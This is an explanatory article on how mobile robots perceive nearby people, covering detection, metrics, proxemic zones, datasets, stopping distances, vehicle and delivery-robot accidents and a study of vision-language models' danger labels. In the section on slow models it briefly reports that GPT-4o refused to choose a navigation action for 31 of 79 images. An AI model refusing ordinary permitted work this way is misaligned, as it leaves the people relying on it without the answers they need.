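# How mobile robots perceive the people around them, and what happens when they fail

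## What does a robot have to perceive to move safely among people?

Mobile robots carry food along pavements, clean shop floors and show visitors around museums. Unlike factory arms behind fences, they share their space with people who have not been trained to work around them and may be looking at their phones. The robots have to reach their destinations without hitting anyone, and preferably without blocking or alarming anyone, a problem researchers call social robot navigation.

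The field is about thirty years old. Two early tour guides, RHINO in Bonn (1997) and MINERVA in Washington (1998), drove among museum visitors for several weeks. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) recounts that both robots treated the visitors as obstacles that do not react. This was practical for avoiding collisions, but such robots tend to get in people's way. Much of the later work tries to give the robot a better model of the people near it, which has to start with sensor data.

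### One cycle of navigation

Navigation software runs in a loop that begins with reading the sensors. A robot usually has one or more cameras, often a lidar (a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces), and wheel sensors that track how far it has rolled. An image from the robot's own camera is called an egocentric image.

The software then locates what is around the robot. It typically keeps a grid map that marks each cell as free or occupied, and a person detector draws a bounding box, a rectangle around each person it finds in the camera image. The box gives the person's direction but not their distance, which has to come from the lidar, a depth camera, or an estimate based on how large the person appears.

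The robot must then predict where people will go, since a walking person will have moved by the time it arrives. The simplest method assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and heading. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe two well-known ways prediction can fail. In the "reciprocal dance", the robot and a pedestrian surprise each other and sidestep back and forth. In the "freezing robot problem", the predictions are so uncertain that the software finds no safe path and the robot stops.

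Planning happens at two scales. A global planner picks a route to the destination as a series of waypoints, mostly ignoring things that move. A local planner chooses the next short stretch of movement, and this is where people matter. Many local planners compare candidate movements by a cost. Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, write it as

C = α · C_goal + β · C_obst + γ · C_social

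The first term falls as the movement brings the robot closer to its goal, the second rises with the risk of collision, and the third rises as the movement departs from what a considerate person would do. The weights α, β and γ set how much each counts. The robot carries out the movement with the lowest total and reads its sensors again. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) puts the usual rate for local planning and control at around ten cycles per second or more.

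### Three designs

The older design is a pipeline in which a detector finds people, a tracker follows them, and a planner keeps the robot clear of them. Engineers can inspect the output of each step and check, for instance, whether the detector marked a person standing by a door. The design's weakness is that the planner can lack context. If it receives only positions and speeds, it can't distinguish a queue from a loose group of people, or a raised hand that means "stop" from a wave.

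A second design adds a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text, to guide the planner. In Song and colleagues' system, a fast detector looks for people, gestures and doors. The software calls the VLM only when the detector finds one, and sends it the camera image, the robot's current speed and heading, and some rules of walking etiquette. The VLM returns a direction and a change of speed, such as moving right and slowing down. The software converts this into a target speed and turning rate, and C_social increases with the difference between a candidate movement and that target. The VLM's output therefore influences which movement the planner chooses, but the planner still makes the choice and still relies on the lidar to detect obstacles.

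Response time is a problem for vision-language models (VLMs). GPT-4V, which Song and colleagues used, took about three seconds per answer, during which someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers roughly four metres. Cai and colleagues still report response times from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. Usually, the fast planner reuses the VLM's latest guidance until new guidance arrives. At ten cycles per second, a three-second delay can mean thirty cycles based on the same old image.

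The third design replaces the separate steps with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction or goal and outputs robot movements. *OmniVLA* (Hirose, Glossop and colleagues, 2025) presents a VLA for navigation that accepts its goal as a position, a picture of the destination or a sentence. According to the project page, its training data covers 9,500 hours from ten robot and vehicle platforms. Other VLAs output higher-level commands. NaVILA, for example, outputs commands such as "forward 75 cm", which a lower-level controller carries out.

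A VLA of this kind has no required step in which it marks a person. It learns largely by behaviour cloning (reproducing recorded movements), and whatever it registers about people stays in its internal numbers. How often the robot takes a new picture depends on the set-up. *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (2026) describes trials in which OmniVLA produced eight future actions from each front-camera image, and the robot executed all eight before taking the next picture. A human checked each plan before the robot carried it out and could demand a new one up to three times per run.

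### Five things to know about a person

"Perceiving a person" covers several different pieces of information, and a system can have one without the others. Different decisions draw on different pieces.

| Decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Whether to be cautious at all, or to call a slower model | That someone is there |
| Whether to steer left or right | Where the person is |
| Whether to brake now or later | How far away the person is |
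| Whether to wait or to cross first | Which way the person is moving, and how fast |
| How much extra room to leave | That it is a person and not an object |

The rows depend on one another. Braking depends on the closing speed as well as the distance, and steering away from a moving person requires a prediction as well as a position. The last row is different because a robot can avoid collisions without recognising people as people. It can stop for anything solid, which is the principle behind laser scanners with certified stops. Recognition starts to matter when the robot should behave differently around people than around objects. A person, unlike a bollard, may step sideways or be bothered by a robot passing at twenty centimetres.

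*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides its test questions for VLMs along similar lines: where people are in a single frame, how they and the robot move over time, and whether and how they are interacting. A one-word answer such as "danger" combines all three, so it may be correct because the model found the man in front of the robot, or because crowded corridors are often dangerous.

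### Visual grounding and how to measure it

Visual grounding is the link between a model's output and the part of the image that justifies it, such as the person who makes a scene dangerous. The three common ways to look for it measure slightly different things.

Researchers can test whether a model perceives a person and uses that information in three ways. The first is to ask the model for a bounding box around the person and compare it with one drawn by a human annotator. This tests whether the model can locate the person, but not whether it used the person in reaching its answer. The second is to use a counterfactual pair, which is two images that differ in only one thing, such as a person replaced by a bollard in the same place. If the output should change but stays the same, it did not depend on that difference. The third is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether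 a model's internal activations contain some piece of information. A successful probe shows that the information is present but leaves open whether the output depends on it. *Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies both counterfactual pairs and probes to OmniVLA.

The standard score for boxes is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the model draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right. Each box covers 20,000 pixels. They share a strip 50 wide and 200 tall, or 10,000 pixels, and together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 10,000 = 30,000. The IoU is 10,000 / 30,000, or 0.33.

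Many evaluations count a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5. With these boxes, the shift would have to stay under about 33 pixels, a third of the person's width. A box with an IoU of 0.33 fails this test, but it still covers half the person and might be good enough for steering. An IoU of 0 is a more serious error because the box misses the person altogether, and the score is the same whether the box is just beside them or on the far side of the picture.

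### Counting misses and false alarms

Box scores don't measure whether the danger label was right. Suppose a model labels 100 images, and 20 of them show a person dangerously close.

| | Model flags danger | Model flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Truly dangerous | 15 | 5 |
| Not dangerous | 10 | 70 |

Recall is the share of truly dangerous cases that the model flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67, and it drops sharply if either is low.

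The model is right on 85 of the 100 images, but a model that never flags anything would be right on 80, with a recall of zero. Their F1 scores for the "not dangerous" class are also close, at 0.90 for the first model and 0.89 for the second. Macro-F1, which averages the classes equally, separates them clearly (0.78 against 0.44). Weighted F1, which counts each class by its frequency, separates them less (0.86 against 0.71) and still gives a fairly high score to a model that misses every endangered person.

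After a false alarm the robot pauses for a few seconds, but after a miss it may drive into someone's legs. For this reason, *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (Rudas and Kuzmenko, 2026) reports recall for the high-danger class separately from weighted F1. It also scores the models' bounding boxes separately from their labels, since a model can give the correct label but the wrong location.

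False alarms also cause problems. A model that flags all 100 images has perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, and a robot that stopped at every flag would never move. Mavrogiannis and colleagues write that stopping without reason near a person can also be unsafe.

### How close is too close?

All of this assumes a standard for "dangerously close". Roboticists mostly borrow one from anthropology. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), Edward T. Hall divided the space around a person into four zones. He had begun by talking to his colleague, the linguist George Trager, from various distances and noting where the voice changed. That gave eight distances, which Hall later cut to four. The metric limits below are the rounded ones roboticists use, as in *Socially reactive navigation models for mobile robots in dynamic environments* (2023).

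| Zone | Distance | Typical use, according to Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | under 0.45 m | Embracing, comforting, whispering |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Talk about personal matters, up to arm's length |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Impersonal business, casual gatherings |
| Public | over 3.6 m | Addressing an audience |

The study of such distances is called proxemics. Roboticists build these distances into planners as a force that pushes the planned path away from people, as a hard boundary, or as one more term in the cost function. *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation* (2020) describes software that takes each person's position, adds the zones around it to the robot's map, and treats the intimate zone as an obstacle. Everything else on the map gets a margin equal to the robot's radius. People the detector misses therefore get only that margin, as ordinary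 objects, if they appear on the map at all. Later models stretch the circular zones into egg shapes, because people care more about the space in front of them.

These numbers look somewhat more precise than they are. Hall called them "only a first approximation". He based them on healthy middle-class adults, mostly from the north-eastern United States, and warned that they do not represent people in general. They also describe distances between people, not between people and robots. *Come Closer* (2023) reports comfortable distances from a stationary robot receptionist ranging from 0.23 to 2.08 metres, which do not match Hall's zones.

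Hall did not set out to measure collision risk either. A robot moving at two metres per second crosses the 1.2 metres around a standing person in 0.6 seconds, so a distance that is comfortable for conversation may be too short for braking. Rudas and Kuzmenko turned Hall's zones into four danger levels, but they labelled the images by eye, without exact distance thresholds.

### Two recordings of robots among people

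Those images came from JRDB, one of two datasets used in many of the experiments on robots' perception of people. *JRDB* (Martín, Patel and colleagues, 2019) contains 64 minutes of recordings made with JackRabbot, a wheeled robot, on a university campus. Of its sequences, 33 were recorded indoors and 21 outdoors, in places such as corridors, cafeterias and plazas. Annotators marked every pedestrian, producing over 2.4 million boxes in the images and 1.8 million three-dimensional boxes in the lidar data. The annotations include each person's distance and how much of the person is hidden.

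Two details affect how to interpret scores based on JRDB. Most of the annotated people are at least five metres away, so close encounters are the minority. The image boxes also cover a person's assumed full body even where something hides part of it, so a model that accurately boxes only the visible upper half of someone behind a counter would get an IoU of about 0.5.

The other dataset, SCAND, records people driving robots considerately through crowds. In *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) had four people steer two robots, a wheeled Jackal and a four-legged Spot, through the University of Texas campus at busy hours, including on two football game days. The dataset contains 8.7 hours and 25 miles of driving in 138 trajectories, with camera images, lidar and the joystick commands. It has no single right answer, since a classifier could tell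 two of the drivers apart 74 per cent of the time from how they drove the same route. Considerate drivers also rarely get into trouble, and Wang and colleagues note that stopping is almost absent from the demonstrations. A model trained to copy SCAND therefore has very few examples of what to do when someone is suddenly too close.

SCAND has tags for situations such as narrow doorways and large crowds, but no labels for where each person is, so researchers who want positions must estimate them. Munje and colleagues used a tracking program to infer each pedestrian's 3D position from the video, then drew numbered circles on the images and on a bird's-eye view. Human volunteers and VLMs answered questions about the same marked pictures, so a tracking error would have misled both.

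## How does a perception failure become an unsafe movement?

A perception error matters to a person only if it changes how the robot moves, or keeps the robot from changing its movement when it should. A robot can overlook someone on the far side of a plaza without consequence, but if it overlooks someone two metres ahead, it may drive into them. The outcome depends on what went wrong and on how much room the robot has to stop.

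### Six kinds of failure

A detector can miss a person altogether, but the software can also find the person and still give the planner misleading information.

| Failure | What the planner works with | Likely movement |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the person | Free space, or an unnamed obstacle if the lidar picks them up | The robot keeps its speed and path, or swerves late |
| The software puts the person in the wrong place | Someone further away, or further to one side, than they really are | The robot brakes late or steers towards them |
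| The detector finds the person late | The right position, with too little room left | The robot makes the right manoeuvre too late |
| The software takes the person for an object | Something that will stay where it is | The robot passes too close or cuts across their path |
| The tracker keeps losing the person | A series of new arrivals with no known direction | The robot fails to yield, or stops and starts |
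| The software does not relate the person to the robot's own body | A person who seems to be clear of the robot | The robot turns or drives on into them |

A robot with a single camera can easily misjudge how far away a person is. Software that estimates distance from how tall a person appears has to assume their real height. A 1.1-metre child who is 3 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 3 × 1.7 / 1.1 = 4.6 metres. If the software assumes the adult height, the robot plans its movement as if the child were 1.6 metres farther away than they are.

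Mistaking a person for an object can be dangerous even when the robot's estimate of the person's position is exactly right, because the planner may send the robot through the space the person is about to enter.

Tracking errors are harder to notice because they can happen even when the detector finds the person in every image and so has perfect recall. To work out which way someone is walking, the tracker must match their box in one image with their box in the next. When the match fails, the tracker starts a new track with no history. Until that track has a few more positions, the software can't distinguish a person walking into the robot's path from one standing beside it.

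The last row of the table concerns the robot's shape. A robot's body extends beyond its camera, and its rear corners may swing outwards when it turns. Someone standing next to a back wheel may be outside the camera image, or visible only as a pair of shoes at its edge. To move the robot safely, the software needs that person's position relative to the robot's whole outline.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

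The time a robot needs to stop is

time needed = reaction time + speed / deceleration + margin

The reaction time runs from the moment the person becomes visible to the moment the brakes act. The margin allows for things like wet ground, a heavy load or an error in the estimated distance.

If a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 0.5 + 1.5 / 1 = 2 seconds to stop, with no margin included. It travels 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 metres before the brakes act and 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 metres while braking, or about 1.9 metres in total.

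If the person is standing still, the robot can just stop in time when it detects them two metres away. If they are walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second while looking at a phone, they cover another 2.8 metres in the two seconds the robot takes to react and stop, so it must start reacting when they are at least 4.7 metres apart. Hall's social zone extends only 3.6 metres. If the robot ignored people until they entered that zone, it would still be moving at about 0.6 metres per second when the two met.

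Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 3 metres per second, the same robot would need 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 metres to stop, about three times as much. Stronger brakes help, but a tall robot that brakes hard may tip over. Steering around the person can take less room than stopping, but only if the software correctly identifies which side the person is on.

### What a slow model costs

The half-second reaction time in this example is optimistic for a robot that relies on a vision-language model. *MAction-SocialNav* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model built to be fast. It takes one camera image and ranks up to six possible actions, such as stopping or moving forward and to the left, making about 1.5 decisions per second, or one every two-thirds of a second. The paper also gives speeds for two older general-purpose models, Claude and GPT-4o, which had to describe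 the scene and predict people's movements before choosing an action.

| Model | Decisions per second | Time per decision | Robot's travel at 1.5 m/s | Gap closed if a person approaches at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAction-SocialNav | 1.524 | 0.66 s | 1.0 m | 1.9 m |
| Claude | 0.452 | 2.2 s | 3.3 m | 6.4 m |
| GPT-4o | 0.314 | 3.2 s | 4.8 m | 9.2 m |

Even with the fastest of the three models, missing a person in one image means the robot travels about a metre further before it stops. The delay can also be longer than the time needed to process one image. If the model handles one image at a time and a person steps out just after it has received one, it receives the next image 0.66 seconds later and produces an answer 0.66 seconds after that. The reaction time is then about 1.3 seconds, and the robot needs 3.1 metres to stop. If the model misses the person in that image, the distance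 rises to 4.1 metres.

A detector that processes ten images per second loses only 15 centimetres for each miss. But misses tend to come in runs, because whatever hid the person in one image, such as a dark coat or a parked bicycle, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. The length of the run matters more than the average miss rate.

These distances would apply to a robot that only the VLM could stop. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a safer design that sends the ranked actions to a conventional local planner. They have not yet run the model on a robot. In their test on 79 images, the model's top-ranked action was acceptable to the human annotators 76 per cent of the time. On average, 26 per cent of the actions it listed for an image were outside the acceptable set, rising from 5 per cent in easy scenes to 42 per cent in difficult ones. The annotators may have left some harmless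 actions out of that set, so this is not a rate of perception errors.

In the same test, GPT-4o refused to choose an action for 31 of the 79 images when given a plain prompt. A robot that depends on such a model needs a rule for what to do when it gets no answer, and continuing with the previous guidance is a poor rule if someone has just stepped into the robot's path.

### A missed person in a pipeline

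When the detector in a pipeline misses a person, the tracker and the prediction step get no new data about them. This may do little harm if the tracker was already following the person, because many trackers bridge a short gap by assuming that people keep walking as before. But when someone first comes into view from behind a pillar, the tracker has no earlier track to continue.

The lidar may still pick up the person's body and mark the spot as occupied on the grid map. This can keep the robot from driving into someone who is standing still. It helps less with a person who is walking, since the map doesn't show where they will be in a second.

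Song and colleagues compared VLM-Social-Nav with a planner that used lidar and had no social term in its cost function. They report that most of that planner's collisions happened when it got in a person's way, for instance by crossing in front of someone at an intersection. The laser measurements were probably good enough to show where the person was, but the planner had no way to work out that it should let them go first.

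### A missed person in a system with a VLM adviser

VLM-Social-Nav sends an image to its VLM only when a detector, YOLO, finds a person, gesture or door. If YOLO misses a man in a corridor and finds no gesture or door either, the VLM never receives the image, even if it would have recognised him. The cost function then has no social term, and the robot drives as it would without a VLM.

The comparison planner gives a rough idea of how serious this could be, because it is the same planner with the social term removed. An earlier version of the study, *Socially Aware Robot Navigation through Scoring Using Vision-Language Models* by Song, Liang and colleagues, gives collision rates for four situations, with 15 runs in each. These rates work out to 14 collisions in 60 runs without the VLM and 2 in 60 with it. In the later version, with 21 runs per situation, the VLM lowered the average collision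 rate by at least 19 percentage points. Both versions count it as a collision when an experimenter had to step in.

One missed image should have a smaller effect than this, because the comparison planner had no guidance for the whole run. The trials also took place indoors, with a participant walking a set path, and the researchers did not make the detector fail on purpose. The trials therefore leave open how often YOLO would miss someone on a crowded pavement, and for how long.

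The detector can also pass a false detection on to the VLM. The sample prompt is a question about how the robot should move "concerning the person in your view". If YOLO has mistaken a coat stand for a person, that question refers to someone who isn't there.

Now suppose that YOLO finds the person but the VLM gets the side wrong. The social term is

C_social = w_l · |v − v_VLM| + w_a · |ω − ω_VLM|

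Here v and ω are the speed and turning rate of a candidate movement, v_VLM and ω_VLM are the values derived from the VLM's answer, and w_l and w_a are weights. Let all the weights be 1 and let the VLM recommend turning right at 0.3 radians per second, although the person is on the right. With invented obstacle costs, and with speed and progress towards the goal equal, the planner compares these totals:

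| Candidate | C_obst | C_social | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right, towards the person | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Turn left, away from the person | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The robot turns right and changes direction only when it is close enough for the obstacle cost on the right to push the total cost above 0.7. The lidar may well prevent a collision, but the person first sees a robot turning towards them. Song and colleagues write that they use the VLM's answer as one cost among several because relying on it alone would not be safe. How much protection this gives depends on how the costs are weighted.

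The robot's low speed also helped. In the sample prompt it moves at 0.28 metres per second, so it travels less than a metre during a three-second wait for an answer. At 1.5 metres per second it would travel 4.5 metres.

### A missed person in a vision-language-action model

If a person has too little influence on a VLA's internal numbers, the model outputs roughly the path it would have produced for an empty corridor. That path can look sensible on a screen. The model may also output such a path when its internal numbers do represent the person, and an observer can't tell which happened from the path alone.

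One perception error can affect several actions. If a robot carries out eight actions per picture, as in the OmniVLA trials, and misses a person in one picture, it will carry out all eight without accounting for that person unless a human supervisor or another sensor intervenes.

Song and colleagues also tested a model trained on SCAND by behaviour cloning. It learned to drive in a similar way to a VLA, though it isn't one. In the earlier version of the study, it collided in 27 of 60 runs. Song and colleagues report that in some cases it did nothing to avoid the participant. It may have failed to detect them, or the considerate driving in SCAND may have included too few emergencies for it to learn from. The collision counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

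### Two road accidents with investigated causes

Investigators have rarely published a full technical account of a pavement robot hurting someone, but they have done so for automated cars, which use similar steps to detect people, track them and predict where they will go. These accounts show how particular errors lead to unsafe movement. They are a poor guide to how badly a small robot would injure someone, because cars are much heavier and faster.

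On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car's sensors had detected her early enough for it to stop. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of early findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), puts the first radar and lidar observations about six seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour. At that speed, the car would travel about 115 metres in six seconds, and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 26 metres.

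The software did not turn those observations into a stable prediction. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software kept changing its label for the woman, including between vehicle and bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so the prediction step treated her as a new object even though she was crossing the road steadily.

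The software determined that emergency braking was necessary only 1.3 seconds, or about 25 metres, before impact. Immediate hard braking would probably not have prevented the collision, but would have reduced the impact speed from 19 metres per second to around 4. The car did not brake at that point because Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce erratic behaviour, and relied on the human operator to intervene. This reduced the harm from false alarms but removed a protection against misses. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, so the perception errors explain only part of the accident.

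The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

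The perception failure came after the impact, when the software classified the frontal collision as a side collision. It was programmed to respond to side collisions by pulling over to the kerb, so it moved the car forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour, dragging the woman underneath. An error in locating the car added to the problem, because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that her feet and lower legs were visible in the left wide-angle camera the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

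Exponent found no fault in the sensors, but the software did not connect a pair of legs at the edge of an image with a body under the car. Pulling over is normally cautious, but here it added to the woman's injuries. The report concluded that a human driver would have done better, according to Carrier Management (2024). A delivery robot has the same problem on a smaller scale if it knocks someone over and then tries to resume its route.

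### Incidents with pavement robots

The most widely reported recent case happened in Tallinn at about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, when a delivery robot run by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports up to nine injured. The bus hit the robot and, according to BRF's *Estland*, flung it across the road.

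Starship attributes the robot's misreading of the red light to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals line up, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The company has since routed its robots away from the junction. This is the operator's own account, and two days after the accident the police had yet to establish what happened. Starship's account also doesn't explain why the robot moved into the path of a bus.

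Accounts differ on what the robot did next. The city's transport company says the robot left before the police arrived, which may be an offence. Starship says its data show that the robot moved to a safe place beside the road and stayed there for several minutes.

If Starship is right about the cause, the robot misread a signal rather than failing to detect a person. A driver reacted to the robot, and people it never touched were hurt. Even a perfect person detector would have helped little, because the injured people were inside the bus. A test that counts only contact between robots and pedestrians would miss this kind of harm.

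*Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in Arizona against Starship by a 73-year-old woman, who alleges that one of the company's robots pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. If that is what happened, the robot may have failed to detect her on the ground right in front of it, or it may have detected her and driven on. The allegation alone doesn't show which, and a court would first have to establish the facts.

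Another account, 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, is based on a police report. It describes a Starship robot knocking over a pedestrian at Arizona State University, and a company employee then wanting to offer her insurance details and promotional codes. The two accounts may describe the same event. The police report is better evidence that a collision happened than of what the robot's software detected beforehand.

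Robots have also hit stationary objects. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an automatically generated incident monitor entry, describes delivery robots shattering glass panels in Chicago and Valence, with no reported injuries. It attributes the crashes to the navigation software. Glass may have contributed, since much of a lidar's light passes through it, but the entry is not a technical investigation.

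It is hard to tell from such cases how dangerous pavement robots are. There seems to be no official count of the injuries they cause. The Machine Record, a private register, lists the Tallinn accident based on press reports, without a document from a regulator or court. Journalists are more likely to cover a robot that collides with a bus than one that bruises someone's ankle, so a register built on their reports will miss many minor injuries. Calculating an injury rate would also require knowing how far the robots have driven among people, including on the many trips when nothing happened.

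## Can a model give the right danger level without locating the person?

A vision-language model can output a danger level for a scene and a box around the person who makes it dangerous. Either output can be right when the other is wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person located | Person not located |
|---|---|---|
| Danger label right | The robot can slow down and steer to the correct side | The robot slows down, but may steer towards the person |
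| Danger label wrong | The robot has the right position but passes too fast, or stops for someone far away | The robot drives on as if nobody were there, or brakes for no reason |

A correct label without a location is the hardest of the four to notice, because a test that scores only labels counts it as a success. It may be harmless if the robot uses the label only to limit its speed and gets people's positions from a lidar or a separate detector. It becomes a problem when the software also relies on the model to choose which side to pass on, as VLM-Social-Nav does, or when the robot moves somewhere new. A model that has learned to label crowded places "high danger" may miss a person who steps out of a doorway in an otherwise empty corridor.

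Sometimes there is no person to locate. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines attention, the weights that set how much each part of an image contributes to a model's next step, in an older VLM called LLaVA-1.5. In about 22 per cent of the correct answers, attention was scattered across the image. Most of these answered questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. "Minimum danger" in an empty corridor is similar, since no single region justifies it. "High danger", however, is correct only if a particular person is close.

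Conversely, a model can focus on the right object and still give the wrong answer. In about 15 per cent of the failures sampled in the same study, LLaVA-1.5's attention fell on the right object, such as a chair, but the model answered that there was no chair. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports the same kind of failure. In *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a test on road scenes in Bangladesh, one model correctly named a bus or truck blocking the view as the hazard but got its timing and severity wrong.

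### An experiment with 1,243 robot images

In August 2026, Rudas and Kuzmenko tested whether a model can give the right danger level without locating the person. They chose 1,243 robot images from JRDB, 713 taken indoors (208 of them in poor light) and 530 outdoors, and sorted them by eye into four danger levels.

| Level | Images | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | 222 | A person is in the close personal space; collision or discomfort is unavoidable without immediate action |
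| Moderate | 407 | A person is in the personal or close social space; the robot should adjust its path |
| Low | 299 | A person is present at a safe distance; the robot should keep monitoring |
| Minimum | 315 | No proxemic risk |

Rudas and Kuzmenko tested three open-weight models small enough to run locally: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B and SmolVLM2-2.2B (the B stands for billions of parameters). Each model had to return a distance zone, an estimated distance, a bounding box and a danger level. They scored the danger level and the box separately.

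Every model received three prompts. The simple prompt described the task briefly, the moderate one added instructions and limits on the output, and the advanced one led the model through a chain of reasoning about visual cues.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The training set had 200 images, 50 for each danger level, from different videos than the test images. The first round adapted only part of the attention layers, and the second adapted most of the model's main layers.

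The table gives averages over the three prompts. It has no second-round row for InternVL because the paper doesn't report one.

| Model and stage | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | High-danger recall | Mean IoU | IoU above 0.5 | IoU of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| Qwen, no fine-tuning | 0.280 | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.459 | 54.5% | 21.6% |
| Qwen, round 1 | 0.254 | 0.211 | 0.432 | 0.413 | 48.1% | 23.6% |
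| Qwen, round 2 | 0.276 | 0.234 | 0.440 | 0.419 | 48.2% | 23.0% |
| InternVL, no fine-tuning | 0.304 | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.127 | 2.3% | 40.4% |
| InternVL, round 1 | 0.300 | 0.230 | 0.033 | 0.124 | 3.1% | 42.6% |
| SmolVLM, no fine-tuning | 0.288 | 0.212 | 0.016 | 0.061 | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| SmolVLM, round 1 | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.069 | 0.046 | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| SmolVLM, round 2 | 0.274 | 0.227 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.5% | 66.7% |

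The predicted danger labels were poor, and no row in the table reaches the weighted F1 of random guessing. A program that always answered "moderate" would be right on 407 of the 1,243 images, or 33 per cent, which is more accurate than any row. But it would never flag a high-danger image, and its weighted F1 would be only 0.16.

The models differ much more in how accurately they place the boxes. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's box overlapped the true one by more than half in 54.5 per cent of cases, while the other two models' boxes almost never did. Fine-tuning barely changed the labels and made the boxes slightly worse. Rudas and Kuzmenko suspect that 200 images were too few, and that the extra training made the smallest model forget some of what it had learned before.

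### High recall can come from flagging almost everything

Qwen's recall for high danger, about 0.4, looks much better than the near-zero recall of the other two models. With the advanced prompt and one round of fine-tuning, Qwen reached 0.79, correctly labeling about 175 of the 222 high-danger images.

Recall depends on both how often a model outputs "high" and how well it picks out the dangerous images. A program that always outputs "high" has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 222 / 1,243, or 0.18. A program that outputs "high" for a random 79 per cent of the images would, on average, match Qwen's recall of 0.79, again with a precision of 0.18.

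Only precision can distinguish Qwen from that random program, and Rudas and Kuzmenko describe Qwen's precision in this setting as very low. At a precision of 0.20, Qwen would flag about 880 of the 1,243 images. Its recall for two of the other three levels was only 0.10 and 0.02, as one would expect from a model that outputs "high" most of the time. InternVL and SmolVLM rarely output "high". The gap between them and Qwen may therefore come partly from how readily each model outputs that word, and only partly from what it detects in the image.

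A driving benchmark, *DRAMA-X* (2025), gives a more extreme example. In one set-up, a VLM listed the objects in a scene and their relationships, and GPT-4o judged from the list whether the scene was risky. The F1 score for risk was 95 per cent when Qwen2.5-VL made the list and 94 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although Qwen had located 49 per cent of the annotated objects and Gemini only 1 per cent.

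Despite its large scale, this is weak evidence that a model can give the right danger level without locating the person. Because 97 per cent of the scenes were risky, a program that always answered "risky" would have an F1 score of 98 per cent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for risky scenes and the recall for safe ones, was 49 per cent with Qwen and 52 per cent with Gemini; chance would give 50 per cent. The labels contained almost no information about which scenes were risky, so they could hardly have depended on finding the right person.

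Some newer tests include scenes that look alarming but are safe. *EgoSafetyBench* (2026) has 1,200 robot-view scenarios and requires a model to catch unsafe situations without intervening in routine ones. Such false alarms occurred in *BD-HazardVLM*, where every model tested reported a hazard in one frame that had no major hazard.

### Were the boxes better when the labels were right?

If a model finds the person and uses their position to choose the danger level, its boxes should be more accurate on the images it labels correctly. Rudas and Kuzmenko found no such improvement, with a mean IoU of 0.204 on correctly labelled images and 0.215 on incorrectly labelled ones. They conclude that the models generally do not take people's location into account.

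The two averages pool three models. Qwen drew by far the best boxes but had the lowest accuracy, so it contributes relatively little to the correctly labelled group. If each model's boxes were equally good on its right and wrong labels, combining the accuracies and mean IoUs in the table, with every row weighted equally, would give pooled averages of 0.207 for correct labels and 0.215 for wrong ones. Pooling alone can therefore produce most of the gap, so the lower average for correct labels doesn't mean that worse boxes go with better labels.

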